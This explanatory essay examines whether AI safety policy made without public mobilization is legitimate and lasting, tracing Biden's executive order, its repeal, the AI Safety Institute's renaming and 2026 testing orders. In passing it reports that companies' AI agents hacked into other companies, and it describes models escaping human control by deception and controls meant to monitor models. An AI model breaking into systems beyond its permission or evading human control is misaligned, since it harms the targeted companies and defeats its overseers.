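# AI policy made without public mobilization: is it democratically legitimate, and does it last?

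## What is AI policy made without public mobilization, and why might that matter?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety policy consists of the laws, orders and agreements that governments use to try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. In the United States, much of it has come from presidents, their advisers and the companies that build the systems, and few citizens organised to ask for it. Public mobilization is organised, visible action by many citizens in support of a policy, such as voting on it, calling their representatives, marching or joining campaigns. Policy made without it raises two separate worries. One is about democratic legitimacy, a policy's right to bind people because of how officials made it or what it achieves for them. The other is about durability, how long a policy stays in force and keeps its effect.

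American AI policy since 2023 gives grounds for both worries. President Joe Biden's order on AI safety, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), opened with the words "By the authority vested in me as President". Less than fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump opened *Executive Order 14148* (2025) with the same words and used it to revoke Biden's order, as he told Congress that March in *House Document 119-28* (2025). In June 2026 Trump signed his own order on advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, some of the new order's tasks resemble those in the order he had revoked.

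### Four instruments, from the easiest to undo to the hardest

A voluntary commitment is a company's promise to a government. No law enforces it, so the company can drop it. In July 2023 seven firms (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made such promises, which the Biden White House published as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The firms agreed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, to guard the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The White House presented this as a first step and said in the same announcement that an executive order and a push for bipartisan legislation would follow.

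Trump's government has also used voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 six technology companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, and in December officials and companies set dates for carrying it out. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. Missing these dates would not break any law. But the law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that such promises can shape expectations of reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that never signed.

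An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide written for Congress, describes the usual process. An official drafts the order, the Office of Management and Budget circulates the draft among agencies for comment, government lawyers check that it is legal, and the president signs it. This process does not require anyone to consult the public, and presidents have issued important orders without following it. An order does need authority from the Constitution or a statute, and that authority can allow an instruction to agencies to affect private companies. According to the law firm Covington, in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), the testing and reporting duties in Biden's AI order rested principally on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law.

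An executive order stays in force after the president who issued it leaves office, until a court strikes it down or a president changes it. Congress can also cancel its legal effect if the order rests on a power that Congress delegated. But a president can normally revoke an order alone, immediately and for any reason. Richards gives the example of a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that required most federal contractors to post notices telling employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked it in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in January 2009. Guidance documents and policy letters, which agencies issue without formal procedure, are about as easy to withdraw.

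Agencies, by contrast, make rules under power that Congress has delegated, and those rules have the force of law. An agency must normally announce a proposed rule and take public comments, generally for at least 30 days, and it must repeat these steps to repeal the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *With the Stroke of a Pen* (2016) explains that anyone injured by the repeal can then sue, and that the court will expect a "reasoned analysis" for the change. A new president can avoid this process by freezing rules that agencies have not yet published in final form, and Congress can sometimes overturn a finished rule through a fast procedure under the Congressional Review Act.

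Only a later statute or a court can remove a statute passed by Congress. On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official documents. Arnold & Porter's lawyers note that this changes no statute and puts no obligation on private parties, and that only Congress can alter the legal definition of AI. That definition is in a chapter of the U.S. Code that Congress created with the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The statute is still law, but Biden's order, which appears as a note beneath it in the same chapter, is no longer in effect.

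This ranks the instruments by how hard their text is to remove, but officials can stop enforcing a statute that is still on the books, and a revoked order may leave behind offices, standards or habits that continue without it. Governments keep using the instruments that are easier to remove because they are quicker to adopt. The Congressional Research Service treats the fragility of orders as a tradeoff for their speed.

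### Insiders and outsiders

People who want a policy can influence these instruments by two routes. Insiders rely on access. They advise officials, testify as experts, take jobs in government or negotiate on behalf of companies. Before the 2023 commitments, Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies in May, Biden met experts in San Francisco in June, and Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in July. According to *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, the AI safety movement has historically worked this way, through people inside the leading laboratories, government and think tanks. The article credits them with real but fragile gains in Washington, London and Brussels.

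The purest recent case is a framework that White House officials settled in August 2026 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. Under it, developers may give the government a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, for up to 30 days before release. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the administration does not plan to publish the framework. Trump's June order had already allowed officials to classify the test that decides which models count, and had left that decision to the director of the National Security Agency. Complaints came from opposite directions. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable rules, said, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, saw a licensing regime being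 created in private. Smaller laboratories feared losing customers to models the government had endorsed.

Outsiders apply pressure by campaigning, protesting and trying to make politicians fear for their seats. PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most advanced AI systems, runs campaigns and demonstrations, and the activist Michaël Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. Donors can apply electoral pressure too. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by AI investors and executives, claims to have raised $140 million. Its spending may sway elections, but it does not count as public mobilization because it needs only a few donors.

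A campaign can lobby lawmakers and build popular support at the same time, as the British movement against the slave trade did. That movement took twenty years, from the founding of its committee in 1787 to the Slave Trade Act of 1807.

### Why a favourable poll is not mobilization

Americans tell pollsters that they want AI rules. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report from the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, describes a survey in which voters preferred required safeguards to both no regulation and a ban, with negligible differences between the parties. The pollsters paired most options with the strongest objection to them, which makes people less likely to agree without thinking, though the group has an interest in the result. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules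 for AI safety and data security even if development slowed down.

Far fewer people turn up to protest. The forum post *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* counted a little over 1,000 people who had committed to a planned march on Washington against superintelligent AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put attendance at a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred.

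The gap exists because answering a poll takes little effort, and a respondent can want AI rules while caring much more about rent, wages or abortion. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to talk to the public about AI risk, collects findings that people broadly favour strong regulation of AI but rank it low beside other issues, and that when an issue has low salience (the attention that voters and politicians give it), elites and institutions mostly determine the outcome. A senator who reads that 80% of voters want safety rules still does not know how many would vote against her for blocking them. If almost none would, she can ignore the poll. A poll alone is therefore weak support for claiming a mandate, meaning that voters have authorised a particular policy.

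Polls still have some value. Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* that politicians care about visible support mainly as a sign of a wider mood, and that the public's latent sympathy already helps safety proposals. He worries that organising this sympathy would make it look manufactured. His warning about tactics is fair, but he concedes that the support is still latent.

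### The right to bind and the power to last

Legitimacy and durability can come apart, and four invented cases show how.

Suppose a party campaigns on mandatory testing of frontier models, wins, and passes a law requiring it after open hearings. The other party later takes power and keeps the law because hospitals and banks have come to rely on the results. The policy is legitimate and it lasts. Suppose instead that voters change their minds and elect a party that promised to repeal the law, and it does. The law didn't last, but it was just as legitimate, because the same electorate made both decisions.

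In the third case, an official and three large companies privately write a testing standard designed to exclude smaller rivals. They never publish it, but procurement officers copy it into contracts, and twenty years later companies must still meet it to sell AI to the government. It has lasted partly because nobody outside the group knew enough to object. The policy in the final case is neither democratically legitimate nor durable. A president who told voters he would leave AI alone signs an order that one company drafted to disadvantage its competitors, and his successor revokes it within a week.

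Some real policies would be legitimate under one theory of legitimacy but not another. Under a theory that considers only results, even the secret standard might be legitimate if it kept people safe. But under any of these theories, a policy can be legitimate and still be revoked, or last a long time without people's consent.

### Two rival arguments

Ben Wilhelm, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, quotes a counselor to George W. Bush who in 2008 described an order as one that "future presidents have to repeal or live with". Which they choose may depend on whether the public is organised. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* suggests that an organised public may be the missing half of what keeps any safeguard in place. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will act on AI one way or another, and that the organised groups that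 show up will shape the law.

1. Insiders can win a policy without building a constituency, a group that will defend the policy because it benefits from it or cares about it.
2. A new government that dislikes a policy will remove it if removal costs little.
3. Organised public support is what makes removal costly.
4. So a hostile successor will cheaply remove a policy that insiders won alone.

The third premise is the doubtful one. Legal procedure also makes repeal harder, because an agency that repeals a rule must gather its reasons and may have to defend them in court, whether or not the public mobilized for the rule. Companies can be a constituency too, if they have built their business around a rule and would lose by its repeal. Even if the argument holds, it shows only that policy without a public behind it is weak, and campaigners also need to show that policy with one survives.

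The precision argument comes mostly from Leicht. He thinks people join movements around vague ideas and specific demands, and that changing a demand later feels like betrayal. But as AI develops, the demands that make sense keep changing. By his account, a movement formed around a pause at the abilities of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, or around a fixed threshold for the computing used in training would have an unworkable platform today. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but a fall in the risk of an AI catastrophe can't be measured that way. Leicht adds in a later essay, *Seductive Salience*, that some AI policies must be so exact that the second-best version does harm. His example is heavy-handed safety regulation, which he expects to push companies into using their strongest models only in-house,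 where the public has less leverage over them.

1. Mass movements hold together around simple demands and find it hard to change them.
2. AI safety needs technically precise rules, and a near miss can be worse than nothing.
3. Those rules must change as the technology changes.
4. Politicians under public pressure supply what the movement demands.
5. So mobilization yields worse policy.

Cathy Rogers, a researcher who co-wrote a report on AI protest for the group Social Change Lab, told Transformer that technical and policy people underestimate what the public can understand, which challenges the first premise. The reasoning also has a gap, because a movement could demand an institution and leave the details to its staff. "Set up a regulator that can stop a dangerous release" is a simple demand that need not change every year, even if the regulator often revises its thresholds. The LessWrong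 post cites a figure of 89% of Britons in favour of an independent AI regulator with real enforcement powers. They may not march for one, though, and Leicht would probably say they wouldn't, since he thinks modest demands such as transparency rules lack the scale to rally anyone.

The two conclusions are compatible, and if both are true, governments must choose between careful but short-lived rules and crude but durable ones. Neither argument settles the question of legitimacy, as Leicht recognises. He admits that his advice to keep delicate questions away from public attention delays some of the public's say, and that this troubles him. He answers that elected representatives may try to work out a solution during their term and let voters judge the record afterwards. This assumes that voters can see the record, which is hard to reconcile with a framework that the government will not publish.

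## What happened to executive AI policy when governments changed?

Biden published his AI order in full, so voters could judge it in 2024. Republicans campaigned on repealing it and won, and Trump repealed it on his first day back in office. Ordinary voters had much less to do with creating the order than with repealing it.

### How the order came about

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, led the work from the White House. His main partners included Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. They could draw on the 2023 meetings with company heads, researchers, unions and civil rights groups, and they also took less publicized advice. In December 2023 Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had played a key part in preparing the order after receiving large grants from Open Philanthropy,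 a foundation that funds work on AI risk. The story strengthened suspicions that a small group worried about catastrophe had written federal policy. The text only partly supports this. It has long passages on workers, discrimination and privacy, the concerns of unions and civil rights groups, so other insiders helped shape it too.

Biden's order also required agencies carrying it out to consider, where feasible, the views of industry, academics, civil society, unions and foreign allies (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2023). It gave no specific role to citizens who belonged to no organised group.

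Biden acted alone because Congress was not ready to pass anything. ChatGPT had been out for less than a year. Republicans held the House, which had no speaker for most of October 2023. Democrats held the Senate, where Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was still educating colleagues through closed forums with company heads and researchers. Biden signed the order on 30 October, five days after the House chose a speaker, and said that Congress still needed to act.

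Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for the strongest provision of his order. The act lets a president gather information from industry to make sure the country can supply its defence, and the administration reasoned that officials could not guarantee a supply of safe and reliable AI without knowing what companies were building. A second provision, aimed at foreign hackers who rent American computers, relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and on a national emergency over cyberattacks that Barack Obama had declared in 2015. Republican critics objected that Congress had never meant the Defense Production Act for this purpose. Trump revoked the order before any court settled the question.

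### What the order required

The reporting duty applied to companies that were developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were very large models that were trained on broad data, worked across many contexts, and could perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks, or escaping human control by deception. Models with safeguards against such uses still counted.

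Officials cannot easily tell whether a model meets this description before someone tests it, so the drafters added an interim threshold based on the computing used in training, which a company can measure in advance. A company had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic), or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of the general threshold, so the drafters were aiming at the next generation of models.

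Owners of computing clusters had to report too, if a cluster could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform the 10²⁶ operations that made a model reportable. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so training would take longer.

Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, was to write guidance on how to run such tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real events or replicate itself. These rules only required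 companies to report, so a company with alarming results could still release its model.

Much of the remaining text set tasks for agencies, which the law firm Brownstein lists with their deadlines in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The Treasury had 150 days to report on AI and cybersecurity in banking. NIST had 270 days, until late July 2024, to write guidelines for developers. The Department of Energy also had 270 days to plan tools for testing whether models could help with nuclear, chemical or biological threats.

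One of these tasks could have made safety guidance mandatory. Homeland Security had 180 days to work safety guidelines into its advice for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. White House officials then had 240 days to start making suitable parts of the guidelines mandatory. The second deadline, counted from the signing, fell around 23 December 2024, seven weeks after Trump won the election and four weeks before he took office. Agencies had no realistic chance of finishing a binding rule in those four weeks.

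### The repeal

In their July 2024 platform, Republicans called Biden's executive order on AI dangerous and promised to repeal it and instead support AI development rooted in free speech and human flourishing. This gives the repeal a better claim to a mandate from voters than the order had, because Biden was elected in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and could not have asked voters about frontier models. But the pledge took up two sentences of the platform, and few people are likely to have voted for Trump because of it.

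Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 with Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Federal Register, 2025). He rescinded 78 orders and memoranda that day, according to the White House's later *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. In the Federal Register's list, the AI order is one line between an order on COVID-19 vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. Trump gave reasons for the rescissions as a group, citing diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and inflation, but did not mention AI.

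Trump also told two of his advisers to review what agencies had already done under the revoked orders and rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate.

Three days later Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, which the Federal Register (2025) published as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Its goal was "global AI dominance" in order to promote human flourishing, the phrase from the platform. Trump's advisers had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever conflicted with that goal or stood in its way. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, granting exemptions if they could not do so immediately. Trump gave his budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on the government's own use of AI, and his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. He kept Biden's definition of AI, which both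 orders took from the statute.

So the test was whether a policy obstructed the new goal, and an official who found something useful in Biden's programme could keep it.

### What ended and what stayed

The table below includes the chip export rule and the AI Safety Institute. Both originated separately from the order, but Biden's government treated them as parts of the same effort.

| Part of Biden's programme | State on 20 January 2025 | What happened under Trump |
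|---|---|---|
| Duty to report large models and clusters | Commerce had proposed a detailed rule but not finished it | Ended with the order |
| Reports and technical guidelines | Agencies had published most of them | Stayed available, with some revisions |
| Homeland Security's AI advisory board | Active | The department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees |
| Guidance on federal use of AI | In force | The budget office replaced it in April 2025 and kept much of its structure |
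| Rule on exports of AI chips (the diffusion rule) | Published, but companies did not yet have to comply | Commerce announced its repeal in May 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute | Testing under agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | The government renamed it twice, and testing continued |

The reporting duty was the only part that made AI developers disclose anything about their models, and it disappeared. Commerce had begun collecting information early in 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to report every quarter, but Biden left office before the department finished it. A final rule would at least have forced Trump's officials to go through a repeal procedure, but they could abandon a proposal by doing nothing. The planned rule on foreign customers of cloud computing companies was also unfinished when Biden left.

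Reports and guidelines fared better because agencies had already finished them. The Treasury published its banking report in March 2024, and NIST published its main guidance for generative AI that July. Trump could not take back what banks and developers had already read, but he could have such documents rewritten. In his July 2025 action plan, he told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that predates Biden's order.

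The guidance on federal use of AI changed less than Trump's language about it suggests. In April 2025 his budget office issued two new memoranda that kept minimum safeguards for the riskiest uses and the chief AI officers Biden had told agencies to appoint. The memoranda also merged Biden's two categories of risky use into one and dropped much of the material on equity. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* counts the government's approach to AI governance among the policies that carried over from Biden to Trump.

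Part of the explanation is that some of this policy began under Trump. In December 2020, shortly before leaving office, he ordered agencies to publish inventories of how they use AI. Biden left that order in force, Congress wrote the inventories into law in 2022, and the 2025 memoranda kept them. The order had already survived one change of party, and neither party had campaigned against it.

The diffusion rule failed even though it had the force of law. The Commerce Department published it on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. It let eighteen close allies buy advanced AI chips freely, limited how many most other countries could import, and kept US adversaries shut out. It also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. Companies had until 15 May to comply. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, and the cloud company Oracle publicly attacked the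 rule.

On 13 May, two days before the deadline, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it in the meantime. It argued that the rule would burden companies and offend dozens of countries in its second group. The requirement to take public comments first, which usually protects agency rules from quick repeal, did little here because export rules are largely exempt from it, and because Commerce could get most of the effect of repeal immediately by not enforcing the rule.

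The limits on selling advanced chips to China that Biden's government introduced in October 2022 stayed in place, although Trump later allowed some sales. Members of both parties in Congress then tried to put stricter export controls into the year-end defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The American AI Safety Institute began as a unit of NIST that would test advanced models. The testing section of Biden's executive order assigns that work to NIST and names no institute, although MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* credits the order with creating the institute. Vice President Harris announced it in London two days after Biden signed the order. So when Trump revoked the order, he did not revoke any text that had set up the institute.

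On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that for too long officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The centre's work changed much less than he implied. It would still test models, write voluntary standards and make agreements with developers, now with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess models from rival countries, and has since evaluated the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The government has its own reasons to want these evaluations, since it seeks AI dominance.

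In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers typically give the centre a model before release, often with its safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what it is capable of. Specialists from other agencies may join in through a taskforce the institute set up in Biden's last months, and some testing can take place in classified facilities. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed with the institute in 2024, renegotiated their agreements to fit Trump's action plan. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, every major American frontier laboratory was now taking part.

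The centre's agreements cover more testing than those of Biden's institute ever did, so by that measure the policy grew after the change of government. But the agreements are voluntary, and the centre has no statute of its own.

The centre has also struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, gave up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country to run the centre in April 2026, but the administration pushed him out after four days. White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the government. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of NIST became acting director. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its model assessments.

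After Trump's September 2026 order on the words "super intelligence", agencies hurried to change their documents. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes the rush at NASA. By October, CAISI had become CAISSI. The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page in November 2026 was almost word for word the one from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

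The centre's reporting lines have probably changed more than its tasks. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report by The Information that three senior officials would move there and answer to the president's science adviser and his cyber director. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story carried by La Nación in November, cites two former officials who said the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. Both accounts depend on unnamed sources, but the sources are different and the accounts are consistent. Critics fear that the White House will soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

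NIST's list of releases from mid-November includes new CAISSI guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing, so the AP story's statement that the centre has stopped publishing its research is also too broad. As far as the evidence goes, the centre has stopped publishing only how particular models performed. Voters and members of Congress would need those results to judge whether a company's model is safe and whether the government's testing is any good.

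The centre receives $10 million a year. In June 2026, a House committee approved a bill to write it into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). As of mid-September, none of the committee's AI bills had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The testing framework that Trump ordered in June 2026 is also voluntary, and his order explicitly gives agencies no authority to use it for mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

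### The British institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute also began without a statute. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced it in November 2023, building on a taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. The institute sat inside the technology ministry, and companies gave it access to their models voluntarily.

Labour won the general election of July 2024 and kept the institute. In November, Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, said he intended to make the companies' voluntary agreements binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. In February 2025 he renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious security risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Lutnick made a similar change in Washington four months later.

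Labour's manifesto had also promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The first King's Speech of the new Parliament repeated the idea more vaguely. The government has not introduced the bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it to align with Trump's administration. More than two years after the election, the institute still has no statutory basis, and its agreements with companies remain voluntary.

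The institute is nonetheless in better shape than its American counterpart, CAISI. By AP's figures, its budget is about eight times CAISI's, which would be roughly $80 million a year. It has run joint tests with CAISI, and Microsoft signed agreements with both in May 2026, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

The British case is the opposite of what we would expect if electoral mandates made policy last. Labour won after promising binding rules in its manifesto but never enacted them, while the institute survived although nobody had campaigned on it. The American repeal was also a manifesto promise, but Trump could keep it by signing an order, while Labour needed a bill, time in Parliament and a willingness to displease the US government.

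### Why some parts survived

Finished work lasted, and so did work that the new government could use. These are the two strongest explanations, because it is easy to see how each would work. A government can't take back a guideline that engineers have already adopted, and a president who wants to beat China at AI can use a team that measures how good Chinese models are, even if a previous president hired it.

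Voluntary participation only partly explains which policies survived. The compulsory reporting duty ended while the voluntary testing agreements multiplied, but the 2022 chip controls are compulsory and they outlived Biden's presidency. A voluntary arrangement that offended the new government would presumably have been ended, as the diffusion rule was. Being voluntary helped mainly because it gave companies no reason to lobby against the institute. OpenAI has even asked for the centre to have more money and support, which makes it part of the kind of constituency that can protect a policy, although a company has its own reasons for wanting a friendly tester.

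Ministers in both countries had already decided to keep the work, so the new name alone probably did not save it. Renaming the work let them present it as their own, but the change came with a narrower remit, since both governments dropped "safety" from the title and bias from the subject matter.

The parts that survived also required the least of companies. The reporting duty came closest to the mandatory testing that many safety advocates want, and it was the first part of Biden's programme to be removed. A policy can therefore look durable because it has become too mild for anyone to bother removing.

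No organised public stood behind the reporting duty in January 2025, so the repeal of the AI order cannot show whether one would have saved it. But with the same signature that day, Trump also revoked orders that had movements behind them. One committed the government to tackling the climate crisis, after years of marches. Another concerned racial equity, and a third reformed federal policing after the protests over the killing of George Floyd. Most of the people who had marched for those causes were not people whose votes he needed, so revoking the orders did him little political harm.

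## Why did AI policy also shift within Trump's second term?

Trump promised during his campaign to revoke Biden's AI order, and he did so after winning the election. In the spring of 2026, his own government changed course twice in twelve days without another election. Trump cancelled an order on testing advanced models hours before he was due to sign it, then signed a slightly weaker version.

### A model that alarmed the White House

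Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was far better at cybersecurity tasks than earlier models. Anthropic feared that hackers could use it to attack critical infrastructure, so it did not release the model to the public. It shared Mythos with the US government and, through Project Glasswing, with a small group of technology companies and financial institutions whose software much of the internet depends on.

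*Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes the White House's next step as a kind of ad hoc licensing for a single model. According to press reports, officials stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to the model. They did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI, although tests by the company and by Britain's AI Security Institute found its GPT-5.5 almost as capable.

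Meanwhile officials spent weeks negotiating an order that would set up a regular procedure, and disagreed about who should run it. The Commerce Department wanted to keep the lead through CAISI, its testing centre, while the intelligence agencies wanted to take over. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already managing much of the response to Mythos. In mid-May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested that the government would license models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, saying the president was not in the business of "picking winners and losers".

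### The cancelled signing

In the week of 18 May, Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other allies of the president published a letter urging him to test and approve powerful AI models before their release. The conservative group Humans First organised the letter. It came closer to public mobilization than anything else in this episode, but the signatories were a small group of prominent activists. They also wanted more than the government was offering, because the draft order made testing voluntary.

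David Sacks, a venture capitalist, had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in late March but still attended official briefings on the draft that week. He reportedly indicated he would not oppose it. On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon.

On Thursday morning Sacks phoned Trump, and the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, with some of the executives already in the air. According to Politico's account, which Kahn relays, Sacks feared that voluntary vetting would work as a licensing regime in practice and slow down releases, and that a future administration could easily make it compulsory. He opposed the procedure partly because he thought it would outlast Trump and grow stronger, which is the opposite of the usual worry about policy made by insiders.

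Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg's role is less certain. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), both men spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Another press account says they called on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had told reporters about the postponement but before he told his staff that the order could not go ahead. If that is right, they may have helped keep the order shelved without causing the cancellation. Semafor also reports that the campaign found sympathetic officials in the vice president's office and in the National Economic Council, whose director had just been talking about licences.

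Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. An unnamed source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that only "doomers", a mocking name for people who fear an AI catastrophe, had wanted the order. Some later articles attribute the remark about doomers to Sacks, but Axios did not.

The companies as a group had not asked for this, and two of the leading laboratories, Anthropic and OpenAI, had indicated that they favoured the order. A former official with access to the president prevailed over both laboratories and over serving officials, which shows how much insider influence depends on who speaks to the president last.

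The day after the cancellation, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extinction risk from AI, published a poll of Republican voters in which 79% favoured government testing of models before release and 87% favoured letting the government block models that threaten national security. The institute has an interest in such results, but other polls lean the same way. The draft would not have given the government the power to block anything.

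### Ninety days became thirty

Trump's reasons for changing his mind again are less clear than his reasons for cancelling. A faction that reportedly included Bessent still wanted the order, and Trump's poll numbers were falling five months before the midterm elections. He signed it on 2 June without a livestream or public ceremony (PPC Land, 2026). The same day, Anthropic said it had extended access to Mythos to another 150 organisations (Fortune, 2026).

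Under the published order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. Those partners can then start fixing weaknesses in their own systems. The 30-day limit covers only the time before the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer.

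In the May draft the period was up to 90 days. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, finds the two texts otherwise nearly identical. Both state that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The drafters had therefore tried to answer Sacks's main objection before he raised it, but the disclaimer had not satisfied him.

The cut gave companies back up to two months, which is valuable when rivals release models every few weeks. There was also a practical case for it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, noted that companies had recently released six models in three months, and it was unclear whether CAISI had the staff to review so many at once. A shorter window would ease any backlog but leave less time to find out what a model can do. Since the arrangement is voluntary and 30 days is the maximum, a company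 may offer less.

Senator Bernie Sanders said the final order did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who later objected to the unpublished framework, doubted that the order would stay voluntary and expected officials to use it to extend their control over AI development. The order's text gives the government little power to compel companies, which supports Sanders's criticism. But the power to choose trusted partners gives officials some of the influence that Thierer feared, because a company left off the list has less time to prepare its defences. That power is also hard to reconcile with Wiles's promise about winners and losers.

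### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked into other companies. Several heads of AI companies then suggested slowing development of the most advanced models. On 29 September, Trump met industry leaders at the White House and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six of them. Musk and Zuckerberg, who had reportedly lobbied against the May order, signed for xAI and Meta, alongside Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed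 Biden's voluntary commitments in 2023.

The one-page accord asks each company for four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. Internal controls should monitor what models can do during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep models from breaking into other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work and fix any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should make its own assessment. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them.

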